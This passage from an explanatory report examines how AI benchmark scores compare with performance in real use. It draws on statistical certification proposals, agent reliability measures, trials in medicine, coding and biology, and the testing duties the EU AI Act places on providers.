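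Parulekar and Liu studied very small models, with one to four layers, and the rare event was the model choosing one particular word or word fragment after a random input. Even in this simple setting, they needed more than 4 billion samples to measure the true probabilities, and the rarest events occurred only about four times. They say their method can estimate risk but cannot certify safety.

### A certificate with a number on it

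In *Bounding the Black Box*, Levy and Perl (2026) believe that a statistical test can support a certificate. They object that laws such as the EU's AI Act require high-risk systems to be safe but don't specify how often they may fail. They propose that a public authority set the highest acceptable failure probability and the conditions in which the system has to meet it. The developer would then test the system, which would pass only if the upper bound on its failure rate was no higher than the limit.

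They use a car that brakes when its camera detects a pedestrian as their example. The authority would specify, for instance, how much glare or how many scratches on the lens the system must cope with. The test has six steps:

1. Draw a random set of pedestrian images that the network classifies correctly.
2. Make many randomly altered copies of each image, within the limits that the authority has set.
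3. Record the highest confidence that the network gives to any wrong answer for each copy.
4. Check whether these confidence scores follow a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve. If they don't, rescale them and check again.
5. Use the curve to calculate how often a wrong answer's confidence would be high enough to cause a failure.
6. Average the results over all the images and add a margin for sampling error.

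Testers can calculate a tiny probability from a small sample if they assume a normal distribution. Suppose a network is tested on 1,000 altered copies of an image. Its confidence in the wrong answer averages 0.20, with a standard deviation of 0.05, and it fails if that confidence reaches 0.50. The failure point is six standard deviations above the average, and a normally distributed value exceeds that about once in a billion times. The rule of three, which assumes nothing about the shape of the distribution, would give a much weaker bound of 3 in 1,000.

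That gain depends on the bell curve still fitting far beyond the observed scores. Suppose glare at a particular angle causes a failure in one copy in 100,000, for reasons that don't affect the other copies. A sample of 1,000 copies will contain no such case 99 per cent of the time. The scores can then pass the check for normality, and the calculation will still give a failure rate of one in a billion when the true rate is 10,000 times higher. Levy and Perl acknowledge that a narrow weakness of this sort could lead to an unsafe system being approved.

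Researchers have compared the method with exact calculations on small networks designed to prevent aircraft collisions, and the results differed by less than 1 per cent. When they tested language models with random typing errors, the confidence scores often failed the normality check even after rescaling. Levy and Perl accept that the method offers no formal guarantee in such cases, although in one comparison its estimates were within 0.17 percentage points of the truth. An error of that size hardly matters when 5 per cent of cases fail, but it amounts to 1,700 cases in a million, so these comparisons can't show that the method works for failures as rare as one in a billion.

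The margin in the last step is also a problem. Levy and Perl calculate it with Hoeffding's inequality, which holds for any scores between 0 and 1 but doesn't use the fact that failures are rare. With 10,000 images and 99 per cent confidence, the margin is 1.5 percentage points. Reducing it to one in a billion would take about 2.3 × 10¹⁸ images, whereas simply counting failures would take 4.6 billion tests if none failed. The gain from the bell curve is therefore lost in the last step. Levy and Perl say that developers can calculate the sample size in advance, but don't calculate it for the braking system, and their example includes no measurements.

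The test also starts only from images that the network already classifies correctly, so if the network never recognizes a pedestrian in a wheelchair, no such image enters the test. The limit in the example is one failure in a billion hours of driving, but the test gives a probability per altered image, and a camera takes many images a second.

These problems do not weaken the case for the first stage, which makes the value judgment behind a pass mark explicit. An authority could publish a limit before seeing any results and let developers choose any test whose assumptions they can defend.

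### The aviation analogy

Levy and Perl take the limit of one failure in a billion hours from aviation, which they regard as proof that complex systems can meet verifiable numerical standards. But Littlewood and Strigini note that the aviation requirement excludes software faults. For software, the industry uses DO-178, a standard for how developers must specify, write and check a program. In their 2011 retrospective, Littlewood and Strigini criticize the position behind an earlier version of DO-178. They say that regulators require a very low failure probability, nobody can prove that a program achieves it, and so regulators accept some other, insufficient method.

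Airline software still has a very good safety record. Levy and Perl repeat a claim from 2011 that no commercial aircraft has crashed because of a failure in software certified under the standard. Two Boeing 737 MAX crashes, in October 2018 and March 2019, have since killed 346 people, and whether the claim still holds depends on what counts as a software failure. In both crashes, a program called MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down because a faulty sensor indicated that it was too high. The program worked as specified, but Boeing had designed it to rely on one sensor at a time and had assumed that pilots would recognize the problem and respond within seconds.

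A test that compared the program's output with its specification would have found no error, however many inputs the testers tried. To catch the problem, someone had to include a broken sensor among the test conditions and count pushing the nose down as a failure. Like any test, Levy and Perl's procedure leaves both decisions to people. Levy and Perl warn that badly chosen conditions could produce a certificate for meeting the wrong standard.

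### Agents that have to succeed every time

An AI agent takes many actions in a row, and small error rates add up quickly. Suppose the clinic lets an agent handle appointments, and a complicated rebooking takes 100 steps. If the agent gets each step right 99 per cent of the time, independently of the others, and one wrong step spoils the result, it succeeds with probability

0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37

To succeed in 99 per cent of rebookings, the system would have to get 99.99 per cent of the steps right. By the rule of three, a test would need about 30,000 steps without an error to confirm that figure.

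Agents often do better than this calculation suggests because they can notice and correct their mistakes. If the agent repairs nine out of ten of its wrong steps, only one step in 1,000 does lasting damage, and it completes about 90 per cent of rebookings. But it cannot repair every mistake. If it wrongly sends a patient a message cancelling an operation, the patient may act on the message before anyone notices. Errors can also occur in clusters, when an early misunderstanding affects every later step.

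Running each task once also doesn't show whether the agent would succeed again. Suppose two agents each complete 80 per cent of tasks in one run. The first always completes the same 80 per cent and always fails the rest, while the second has an 80 per cent chance on every task. If a tester runs every task eight times, the first agent succeeds all eight times on 80 per cent of the tasks, and the second on about 17 per cent (0.8⁸).

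Which agent is better depends on whether the clinic can tell the tasks apart. If it can, it could give the first agent only the tasks it handles reliably and leave the others to staff. It could use the second if mistakes are easy to detect and the agent can try again. For a task the agent gets only one chance at, such as cancelling an operation, the clinic needs to know how likely the agent is to succeed every time such a task comes up. Yao and colleagues introduced a measure of this in 2024 with τ-bench, a set of simulated customer-service tasks. GPT-4o, one of the best models at the time, succeeded in all eight attempts on fewer than a quarter of the retail tasks.

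As with the clinic's messages, repeated runs mainly narrow the error bar for the exact items in the test. An agent that makes the same booking 300 times without a mistake may still get the next patient's booking wrong.

METR's time horizon is the length of task that a model completes half the time. That is a low standard for this kind of work, so METR also reports an 80 per cent horizon. For each model, it fits a curve showing how the chance of success falls as tasks get longer, then finds the length at which the curve crosses 50 or 80 per cent. In METR's first study of the measure, in 2025, the 80 per cent horizon was about a fifth as long as the 50 per cent horizon.

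A clinic would want a success rate well above 80 per cent. The table extends two possible curves to stricter standards for a hypothetical agent with a 50 per cent horizon of 10 hours. One has METR's general shape and the ratio of five to one. The other assumes that the agent is equally likely to make a fatal mistake in every minute of the task.

| Required success rate | Longest task, METR's type of curve | Longest task, constant risk per minute |
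|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10 hours | 10 hours |
| 80% | 2 hours | 3.2 hours |
| 99% | 3 minutes | 9 minutes |
| 99.9% | 12 seconds | 52 seconds |

The curves start at the same point, but at 99.9 per cent the task length on one is more than four times that on the other. METR's tasks vary widely in length, so only some of them provide evidence for any one row, and a few faulty short tasks could change the lower rows considerably. Even if an agent completed 100 different tasks of the same length without a failure, the upper bound on its failure rate at that length would be 3 per cent.

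## What happened when systems that scored well were studied in use?

The calculations so far treat the system as if it worked alone. In the clinic, patients decide what to type, nurses decide which messages to open first, and the internet connection sometimes fails. Any of these can change how often errors happen and how much harm they do. Researchers have studied several high-scoring systems with the people who use them, often alongside a comparison group that didn't use the system. The results range from no benefit to a substantial benefit.

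### People who ask a chatbot for medical advice

*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a language model helps ordinary people decide what to do about their symptoms. The researchers gave each of 1,298 UK adults one or two of ten written scenarios, which ranged from a common cold to bleeding around the brain. Participants had to choose a level of care, from looking after themselves to calling an ambulance, and name the medical conditions behind their choice. Three doctors had agreed on the right level of care for each scenario, and four others had listed the relevant conditions.

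The researchers randomly assigned each participant to one of three models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+) or to a control group. People in the control group could use whatever they normally would at home, and they mostly used a search engine or a trusted website such as the National Health Service's. Each of the four groups gave 600 responses.

When Bean and colleagues gave the scenarios directly to the models, the models named at least one relevant condition in 94.9 per cent of cases and chose the right level of care in 56.3 per cent. People using the same models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5 per cent of cases and chose the right level of care in fewer than 44.2 per cent. The control group chose the right level of care about as often as the model users did, and had 1.76 times their odds of naming a relevant condition. If 33 per cent of the model users named one, for example,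 about 46 per cent of the control group did.

| | Model alone names a relevant condition | Model mentions one in conversation | Relevant conditions in the person's answer (95% interval for the average) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 94.7% | 65.7% | 0.42–0.54 |
| Llama 3 | 99.2% | 67.0% | 0.39–0.50 |
| Command R+ | 90.8% | 73.2% | 0.34–0.43 |
| Control group | | | 0.55–0.67 |

Information got lost in both directions between people and the models. The models were given all the facts when they were tested alone, but in conversation they had only what people told them. Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations and found that in 16 the person's first message left out something the model needed. The person mentioned more symptoms later in only seven of those 16.

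People then failed to pick out the good advice. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34.0 per cent were correct. Of the conditions that people finally listed, 38.7 per cent were correct, little better than if they had picked from the models' suggestions at random. The models also gave inconsistent advice. Two people described nearly identical symptoms of bleeding around the brain, and one was told to seek emergency care while the other was told to lie down in a dark room.

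A buyer choosing by solo performance would have picked Llama 3. Command R+ came last on that measure. It mentioned a relevant condition most often in conversation, but its users gave the worst answers. The differences between models in the last two columns are small enough that chance could explain some of them. Still, the table gives no reason to think that the model that performs best alone is also the best one to give to the public.

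The users were only partly responsible for the failure. On their own, the models chose the right level of care only slightly more than half the time, so even a person who described every symptom and followed the advice would often have sought the wrong level of care. Participants in all four groups also tended to underestimate how serious the condition was, which is usually more harmful than overestimating it.

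The participants were imagining an illness, and someone in real pain might describe their symptoms better or worse. The scenarios covered common conditions, and the models date from 2024. Bean and colleagues expect newer models to do better on medical benchmarks, but are unsure whether the people using them will also do better.

### Code that passes its tests

Researchers can ask whether a coding benchmark applies the same standard as the organisation that will use the code. In an open-source project, maintainers decide which proposed changes to merge, whereas SWE-bench Verified scores them with automated tests.

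METR twice compared test results with human review. In its *Research Update* (2025), an agent running Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 real tasks from two large projects and passed the tests in 38 per cent of its attempts. METR's staff reviewed 15 of the agent's submissions and judged none ready to merge. Four of the 15 had passed the tests, but all four lacked adequate tests of their own, and three had poor documentation. The reviewers estimated that fixing each one would take a person 26 minutes on average, about a third of the time the original task had taken.

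Four submissions is a very small sample. Even if 53 per cent of the agent's passing submissions were good enough to merge, there would be a 5 per cent chance that none of the four was. The reviewers also came from outside those projects and knew that an AI had written the code.

METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) describes a larger study without these weaknesses. Four active maintainers from three projects reviewed 296 changes written by five AI models, without being told who or what had written them. They also reviewed 47 human-written changes that the projects had already merged, and accepted only 68 per cent of them, which shows how much maintainers' opinions vary. METR therefore divided each model's acceptance rate by 0.68, so a model with 34 per cent of its changes accepted gets an adjusted score of 50.

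This adjustment narrowed the average gap between the models' scores from the automated tests and their lower scores from maintainers from 35 percentage points to 24. METR concludes that maintainers would reject roughly half of the AI-written changes that pass the automated tests. Maintainers rejected some changes for poor style, some for breaking other parts of the program, and some for not fixing the fault at all. The automated scores also seemed to rise faster than the maintainers' scores, by 9.6 points a year, but METR considers this weak evidence because the result depends on which models are included.

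OpenAI's audit of the same benchmark found that many tests were too strict, whereas METR mainly found that they were too lenient. Both can be true, because OpenAI looked at problems that a strong model kept failing, where faulty tests are most likely to turn up. METR looked for good code that the tests had rejected and found it for only one of 27 problems, though with so small a sample the true share could be as high as 16 per cent.

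METR does not claim that the agents were incapable of writing acceptable code, since they had one attempt each, while a human developer usually gets comments and revises. OpenAI points out that many of the original changes came out of long exchanges between maintainers and contributors. Better instructions might fix many of the problems with style. When a maintainer rejects a change, the project mainly loses the time spent reviewing and repairing it. The harm could be much greater at a company that merges whatever passes its tests.

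The result may help explain an earlier METR trial, in which experienced developers worked more slowly when they could use the AI tools of early 2025. At the time, the best models could solve 40 to 52 per cent of the problems in SWE-bench Verified by themselves. Acceptance by a maintainer is still a proxy, since merging more code need not lead to more releases or more users.

### Novices in a biology laboratory

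People also use benchmark scores to judge whether a model is dangerous. Language models outperform experts on several sets of questions about laboratory biology, and governments worry that the models could teach untrained people to make a virus. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested this with 153 people who had little or no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates.

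The researchers randomly gave 77 participants access to the internet and the leading language models, with the models' safety filters switched off. The other 76 had only the internet. Everyone worked alone in a laboratory for up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks, on tasks that together resemble the steps for producing a virus. The staff who judged the results did not know who had used a model.

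The main outcome was completion of the three central tasks. Four people with models completed them (5.2 per cent), as did five people without (6.6 per cent). By this measure the models gave no help, but nine successes in total are too few to rule out a large effect in either direction. The 95 per cent interval for the success rate with models runs from about a quarter of the control group's rate to 2.6 times that rate.

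Hong and colleagues had planned for 18.8 per cent of the control group and 40.4 per cent of the model group to finish. The tasks were much harder than expected, so the trial had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

Other results favoured the models. In the model group, 68.8 per cent succeeded in growing cells, compared with 55.3 per cent in the control group, a difference that just missed statistical significance. The model group was also ahead at 21 of the 22 smaller steps the researchers tracked. In an analysis added afterwards, the researchers combined all the tasks and estimated that the models multiplied the success rate on a typical task by 1.4, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62.

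Hong and colleagues suggest two reasons why high scores did not lead to more success. The first is that experts write the benchmark questions in technical language, but a novice may not know what to ask or notice a wrong answer. The models often recommended wrong materials for one of the tasks, and participants who used the models requested the right materials about as often as the control group. The second reason is that some of the work is hard to learn from text. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model.

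A company selling a laboratory assistant could not use this trial to claim that its product works. A regulator could not use it to certify that the models are safe either, because the interval includes a large effect. The models were from mid-2025, and Hong and colleagues warn against treating the result as a worst-case estimate. The study's funders included the Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI companies, which had a representative on its advisory board but no authority over its design.

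### Sepsis alerts and eye screening

Similar gaps appeared before language models. Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and patients do better if doctors treat it early. Epic, which makes the medical record software in many US hospitals, sold a model that estimated each patient's risk of sepsis. The company reported AUCs between 0.76 and 0.83, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) reports an AUC of 0.63 for the model across 38,455 hospital stays in Michigan.

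In every 1,000 stays, about 66 patients had sepsis. At the alert level used in the study, the model flagged 22 of them and missed 44, and it also raised alerts for about 159 patients who did not have sepsis. Doctors had already given antibiotics in time to some of the 22. Only 7 per cent of the patients with sepsis were both flagged by the model and not treated promptly by their doctors. The model raised alerts, correct or incorrect, in 18 per cent of all stays. Mondal and Bhardwaj, who include the model among their 28 cases, mistakenly give this figure as the share of patients with incorrect alerts.

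A different patient population probably explains part of the drop, and another part depends on when the predictions were made. *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues, 2024) studied the Epic model again at the same hospital. The model ranked patients well when predictions from the whole hospital stay were counted, with an AUC of about 0.87. The AUC fell to 0.62 for predictions made before the patient met the criteria for sepsis, and was close to chance for those made before doctors had ordered a blood culture. The model seems to have relied partly on signs that doctors already suspected sepsis, which raises its score without giving them new information.

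Sepsis alerts can still be useful. Tarabichi and colleagues (2022) ran a randomized study of about 600 emergency patients at a Cleveland hospital system, where Epic's alert went to a pharmacist as well as the treating staff. Patients whose alerts were visible got antibiotics after a median of 2.3 hours, compared with 3.0 hours for the others. The patients had just arrived, so doctors had less time to spot the infection themselves, and the pharmacist could act on the alert at once. Wong and colleagues compared predictions with records and did not measure how alerts affected patients' care.

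Google's eye-screening system had trouble with its inputs. It looks for diabetic retinopathy, a complication of diabetes that can cause blindness, in photographs of the back of the eye. In earlier tests, its sensitivity (the share of diseased cases it catches) and specificity (the share of healthy cases it clears) were both above 90 per cent. For *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System*, Beede, Baylor and colleagues (2020) observed nurses at work and interviewed them at 11 clinics in Thailand. The study had no control group.

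The system rejected 21 per cent of the 1,838 photographs that nurses gave it in the first six months, because it rated their quality too low. Many clinics had no dark room for taking them. A patient with a rejected photograph had to see a specialist elsewhere, even if the nurse could see that the eye looked healthy. Some nurses discouraged patients from taking part because they feared the trip would be needless. Slow internet connections also held up the queue.

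Rejecting a blurred photograph is a form of abstention and may be the safest response. But a benchmark built from usable photographs doesn't show how often the system will abstain, and here the rejections meant that patients had to travel. The system could still be useful despite these problems. Ruamviboonsuk and colleagues (2022) later followed 7,651 patients at nine Thai clinics and found that the system caught 91 per cent of sight-threatening cases, compared with 85 per cent for specialists who looked at the same photographs, with almost the same specificity.

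### Mammograms in Sweden

The best evidence of benefit comes from a Swedish trial called MASAI. Two radiologists normally read every mammogram in the Swedish screening program. In the trial, an AI system gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10. The system also marked suspicious areas, but radiologists made every decision. Using the system this way reduced the radiologists' reading work by 44 per cent, according to Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*.

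*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reported the final results for about 106,000 women, half randomly assigned to each way of reading mammograms. The main outcome was the rate of interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between a normal screening result and the next screening appointment. These cancers tend to be aggressive, and some are tumors that the screening missed.

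| | With AI | Two radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Before the trial, the researchers decided to count AI-supported reading as no worse if they could rule out a 20 per cent increase in interval cancers. The observed rate was 12 per cent lower, with a 95 per cent interval from 35 per cent lower to 18 per cent higher, so it narrowly met the standard. The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening* gives the difference as 0.21 per 1,000 women, with an interval that includes zero, so the result does not establish that AI prevents interval cancers.

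The rise in sensitivity was statistically significant, but it needs careful interpretation. Sensitivity is the number of cancers found at screening divided by all cancers, including interval cancers. That was roughly 340 out of 420 in the AI group and 260 out of 355 in the other group. AI-supported reading found about 80 more cancers but led to only 11 fewer interval cancers. Most of the additional tumors would therefore not have caused symptoms within two years. Earlier treatment may save some of those women's lives, while others may have had a tumor that would never have harmed them.

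*European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* takes the more hopeful view, because its expert panel notes that most of the additional cancers were small and invasive and had not reached the lymph nodes. Comparing deaths would settle the question but take many more years.

The trial compared two complete ways of working, with real patients and the program's own radiologists. It measured an outcome that does not depend on the AI system's output or the radiologist's judgment at the time. A hospital with the same software but less experienced radiologists would still need to check whether it gets similar results.

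### A safety net in Kenyan clinics

Penda Health runs 16 primary care clinics in and around Nairobi. Most of its patients see clinical officers, who have three years of training and a one-year internship. Penda's tool, AI Consult, sends the officers' notes to a language model, which checks them for mistakes and returns a green, yellow or red signal. Officers have to read a red alert before continuing, but they can then ignore it.

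Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025), in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, describe how much work it took to get clinicians to use the tool. In the first version, clinicians had to click a button for advice. They did so in about 60 per cent of visits and often disregarded correct suggestions. The second version runs in the background whenever a clinician finishes a section of the notes. Penda had tried waiting until the patient left for the pharmacy or the laboratory, but by then the clinician had usually explained the plan and was reluctant to change it. Penda also had to rewrite the model's instructions because it raised too many red alerts. It chose speed over the more careful answers a slower model can give, because late advice was no use.

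The study covered 39,849 visits, and about half of the clinicians used the tool, AI Consult. Independent physicians who read a sample of the records found 16 per cent fewer diagnostic errors and 13 per cent fewer treatment errors in the group with the tool. The reduction in diagnostic errors amounts to one fewer for every 18 visits, which is a large effect in a busy clinic. Language models rating the same kind of records found larger reductions, of 19 and 22 per cent, so an automated evaluation would have made the tool look better than the physicians' ratings did.

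The physicians judged the clinicians' notes. AI Consult prompts clinicians to write fuller notes, so some of the improvement may have been in the notes alone. In follow-up calls, 3.8 per cent of patients in the AI group said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3 per cent in the other group, a difference that could easily be due to chance. OpenAI, whose model the tool uses, co-wrote the study.

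Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) later studied patients directly in a trial, *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*. They randomly assigned 103 clinical officers at Penda to work with or without the tool and enrolled 9,691 patients. The team included Penda staff but nobody from OpenAI. An expert panel decided whether each patient's treatment had failed within 14 days.

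Treatment failed for 2.2 per cent of patients in the AI group and 2.0 per cent in the control group. After adjustment for clinic and clinician, the odds of failure were 23 per cent lower with AI, but the interval runs from 45 per cent lower to 8 per cent higher. Adjustment reversed the direction of the difference, probably because the groups were unevenly spread across the clinics. One clinic had 1,088 patients in the AI group and 401 in the control group, while another had 90 and 585.

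As in the earlier study, reviewers rated the records more highly when clinicians had the tool. The odds that they considered the diagnosis appropriate were 1.74 times as high, and the odds for the treatment plan were 1.71 times as high. The University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* gives this result in its headline and reports below it that there was no significant change for patients.

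Better plans may not have led to measurably better health for several reasons. About 98 per cent of patients recovered without a treatment failure, so there was little room for improvement, and a trial with fewer than 200 failures can miss a modest benefit. Clinicians also did not follow all the advice. Experts judged 92 per cent of a sample of 1,000 red alerts to be safe and appropriate, but clinicians followed only 19.5 per cent of them fully and another 57.3 per cent in part. Finally, 14 days is too short for a missed case of high blood pressure to do visible harm, although the trial found no improvement in diagnosing that condition either.

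A trial of this size could fail to detect a rare but important benefit. Michigan Public (2026) reports that a clinician named Njeri says the tool alerted her to a child's condition she would otherwise have missed, and a specialist later confirmed the diagnosis. Her account can't show how often this happens, but a handful of such cases among nearly 10,000 patients would barely change the overall failure rate.

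### Where the gaps came from

| Case | Test result | Result in use | Likely source of the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical chatbots | Named a relevant condition in 95% of cases | Under 35% with users, below the control group | Users, and inconsistent answers |
| Coding agents | Passed automated tests | Maintainers would reject about half | Outcome chosen |
| Laboratory novices | Outperformed experts on written questions | No significant gain in finished work | Users, and manual skills |
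| Sepsis alerts | AUC of 0.76 to 0.83 | AUC of 0.63 in Michigan | Patients, and timing of predictions |
| Eye screening | Sensitivity and specificity above 90% | 21% of photographs rejected | Inputs and workflow |
| Kenyan clinics | Fewer errors in rated records | No significant change in treatment failure | Outcome chosen, and advice not followed |

MASAI is missing from the table because it found no comparable gap. Its radiologists did not have to describe anything to the system, which received the same images they did. A patient at home has to put symptoms into words and then judge the reply without training. This may be the main reason the two studies had such different results, but they also differ in the type of AI, the task and the amount of preparation.

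A system that scores well may not help even expert users. Bean and colleagues cite a study in which radiologists read chest X-rays no better with AI than without it, and in both cases worse than the AI alone. In another study they cite, doctors with a language model diagnosed written cases only slightly better than doctors without one, and again worse than the model alone. In MASAI, the system also determined which images got a second reader, so it could affect the result even when the radiologist ignored its marks.

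The history of AI Consult is the clearest evidence that workflow matters, because Penda kept the tool's purpose and most of the staff but changed when the advice arrived and whether clinicians had to ask for it. Korom and colleagues also report that the tool's effect grew after Penda began encouraging clinicians to use it. The two sepsis studies also suggest that workflow matters, though they took place in different hospitals with different patients.

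At the clinic with the message sorter, the share of urgent messages answered promptly therefore depends on how nurses respond to flags as well as on the software's error rate on labelled messages. Suppose the software correctly flags 95 per cent of urgent messages, but nurses who are tired of false alarms open only 80 per cent of the flagged ones promptly. Then 76 per cent of urgent messages get a prompt reply because of the flag. Perfect software would raise that to only 80 per cent, while getting nurses to open every flagged message promptly would raise it to 95 per cent.

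### Whether a better benchmark would have predicted the results

The gap in coding was the easiest to predict. A benchmark that included a maintainer's review would have revealed it without anyone releasing the code, and METR's second study is more or less such a benchmark. It takes more work than automated tests because maintainers have to read every change.

A test on records that hospitals already had could also have exposed the weakness of the sepsis model, if it had counted only predictions that came early enough to help. For the eye-screening system, a random sample of photographs from Thai clinics would have shown how many the system rejects, but not that nurses would then discourage patients from taking part.

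Bean and colleagues tried two ways of predicting their result. They tested the models on 236 medical exam questions from MedQA about the same conditions as their scenarios. The models mostly scored above the human pass mark of 60 per cent, but in several cases where they scored above 80 per cent, users succeeded less than 20 per cent of the time. The researchers also had a language model play the patient. These simulated patients named a relevant condition in 60.7 per cent of conversations, almost twice as often as real people. How well the simulated patients did on a scenario had no relation to how often real people found a relevant condition in it, and only a weak relation to how often real people chose the right level of care.

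The simulated patients also varied less than real people did. In 26 of 30 combinations of model and scenario, all ten simulated patients chose the right level of care or all ten chose the wrong one. A better simulation might be more realistic, but its makers would need results from real people to check it against.

Even a test on real patients' records can leave out important cases. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* compares two versions of a system for reading mammograms, the older of which was apparently the one used in MASAI. The new version gave its highest risk score to 93.5 per cent of the cancers that radiologists had found at screening, up from 87.1 per cent. For interval cancers, which radiologists had missed, the share was 44.5 per cent, compared with 45.0 per cent for the old version. A benchmark made up only of cancers found at screening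 would have shown clear progress, but not that the new version was no better on interval cancers.

The same study reports that several systems now have almost identical AUCs of about 0.93 on Norwegian mammograms, and suggests that the remaining problem may be how best to combine AI with radiologists. If that is right, further gains on the benchmark will be less and less useful to a hospital choosing which system to buy.

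### Which deployments researchers study

These cases don't show how often high-scoring systems disappoint, partly because surprising failures are easier to publish than uneventful successes. Wong and colleagues could study the sepsis model because their hospital used it and had staff who could check it. A small hospital with the same software might never have noticed a problem.

Favourable results are not a random sample either. A company is more likely to open its records when it expects good results, and it can choose a partner that is likely to succeed. Penda had used electronic records since 2017 and had already raised its staff's compliance with medical guidelines from 40 to over 90 per cent with a simpler, rule-based tool. A clinic without that experience might benefit much less from AI Consult.

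Registering a trial in advance helps with part of the problem, because it makes it harder for researchers to hide a disappointing result or change the main outcome afterwards. The trials by Bean, Hong, Agweyu and Gommers and their colleagues were all registered, and only MASAI, the trial by Gommers and colleagues, met the goal of its main comparison. But four trials on three kinds of work are too few to estimate a success rate, and someone still chose which systems to test.

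Most systems are never tested in a trial. Abaluck, Pless and colleagues (2026), in *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery*, note that evaluations of language models in medicine usually look back at existing cases, and that few test the models with real patients' information or in realistic clinical settings. A buyer of a typical product therefore has its benchmark score but no study of how it performs in use.

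## What do certification schemes and laws ask for now?

If nobody has studied the clinic's software in use, the vendor may offer a certificate instead. Organisations already issue certificates for AI, and some laws require something similar, but the assessments behind them cover very different things. An assessor may have looked only at how the vendor runs its business, or may have tested the finished product. To judge a certificate, the clinic has to find out what the assessor examined, whether anybody measured performance, whether the assessment took the consequences of errors into account, and who chose the pass mark.

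### The EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, imposes its strictest requirements on high-risk uses. Annex III lists many of these, including hiring, border control and the triage of emergency patients. Software that sorts messages for a European clinic might fall under that last entry, depending on the purpose its vendor states. According to Mondaq's *EU AI Act*, the European Commission's draft guidelines of May 2026 treat the intended purpose as decisive. Having a nurse check every message would not change the classification.

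The EU AI Act's duties for Annex III uses start on 2 December 2027, 16 months later than first planned. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025) gives missing technical standards as one reason for the delay. For most of these uses, the provider (here, the vendor) assesses its own product and signs a declaration that the product meets the Act's requirements. Some biometric systems need an outside assessor.

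Two of those requirements matter most for the harm that errors cause. Under Article 9, the provider must look for known and reasonably foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, in both proper use and foreseeable misuse. It must then reduce those risks through design as far as is technically feasible, add safeguards against the rest, and inform or train the people who will use the system. The remaining risk must be one that "is judged to be acceptable" (European Commission, *Article 9*).

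VDE, a German association of electrical engineers, explains who makes that judgment: the provider assesses the remaining risk and may not sell the system if the risk is unacceptable. The provider may therefore be judging a risk that falls almost entirely on patients. Britain's safety regulator sets a maximum rate of injury for workplaces, but the Act sets none, and it has no rule for weighing a missed emergency against a false alarm. An authority can dispute the provider's judgment later, but it will have no official figure to compare it with.

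Article 9 is stricter about how the provider tests. The provider has to test before the product goes on sale, against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds" that suit the intended purpose, so it can't set the pass mark after seeing the results. But it still chooses the threshold. By the rule of three, confirming a limit of one miss in 1,000 urgent messages takes about 3,000 urgent messages without a miss, while confirming a limit of one in 20 takes only about 60. Both are probabilistic thresholds, so a regulator who thought the second too lax would have to argue that it does not suit the purpose.

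Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to achieve "an appropriate level of accuracy". Recital 74, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, ties that level to the system's intended purpose and the generally acknowledged state of the art. The state of the art is what the field can currently do, so a medical system could match it and still be less accurate than patients need.

The provider must also declare the level of accuracy and the relevant metrics in the instructions for use. System B from the earlier example was 95 per cent accurate but missed 40 of 100 urgent messages. Whether its vendor could declare only the 95 per cent depends on what counts as a relevant metric, and the clinic would have a good argument that the miss rate does.

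Article 15 requires the Commission to work with bodies such as metrology authorities to "encourage, as appropriate" the development of benchmarks and measurement methods, according to the European Commission's *Article 15* page. This is the article's only mention of benchmarks, and the article does not require providers to pass one.

The article also requires systems to be as resilient as possible to errors that arise from their interaction with people. The medical chatbots that did well alone but badly with users had roughly this problem. Article 9 allows providers to test in real-world conditions but does not require it, so a vendor could try to meet both articles using only labelled messages.

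### Standards for quality management and for accuracy

Engineers can't test software against the word "appropriate", so the EU leaves the technical detail to harmonised standards. The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC write these at the European Commission's request. Once the Commission has cited a standard in the EU's Official Journal, a provider that follows it has a presumption of conformity. The Commission explains that public authorities then have to prove that the system does not comply.

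The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Decision of 23.6.2025 on a standardisation request* (2025) lists ten subjects for standards, including accuracy as a separate item. The Commission wants the standards to include testing procedures and "objectively verifiable criteria" where applicable. CEN and CENELEC missed the original deadline of April 2025 and the new one of August 2025.

The standards bodies finished the standard on quality management first. Digital Policy Alert reports that they adopted EN 18286 on 12 July 2026 and that it became applicable on 14 October, after the Commission had cited it. The presumption of conformity it brings covers only Article 17, as the law firm Arthur Cox notes in *Horizon Scanner* (2026), although CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) announces that the standard "changes everything". Article 17 requires a provider to have written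 procedures for such things as design, testing and incident reporting, but it doesn't set a result that the tests must reach. A vendor that followed the standard for System B would still have to defend the system's 40 misses under Articles 9 and 15.

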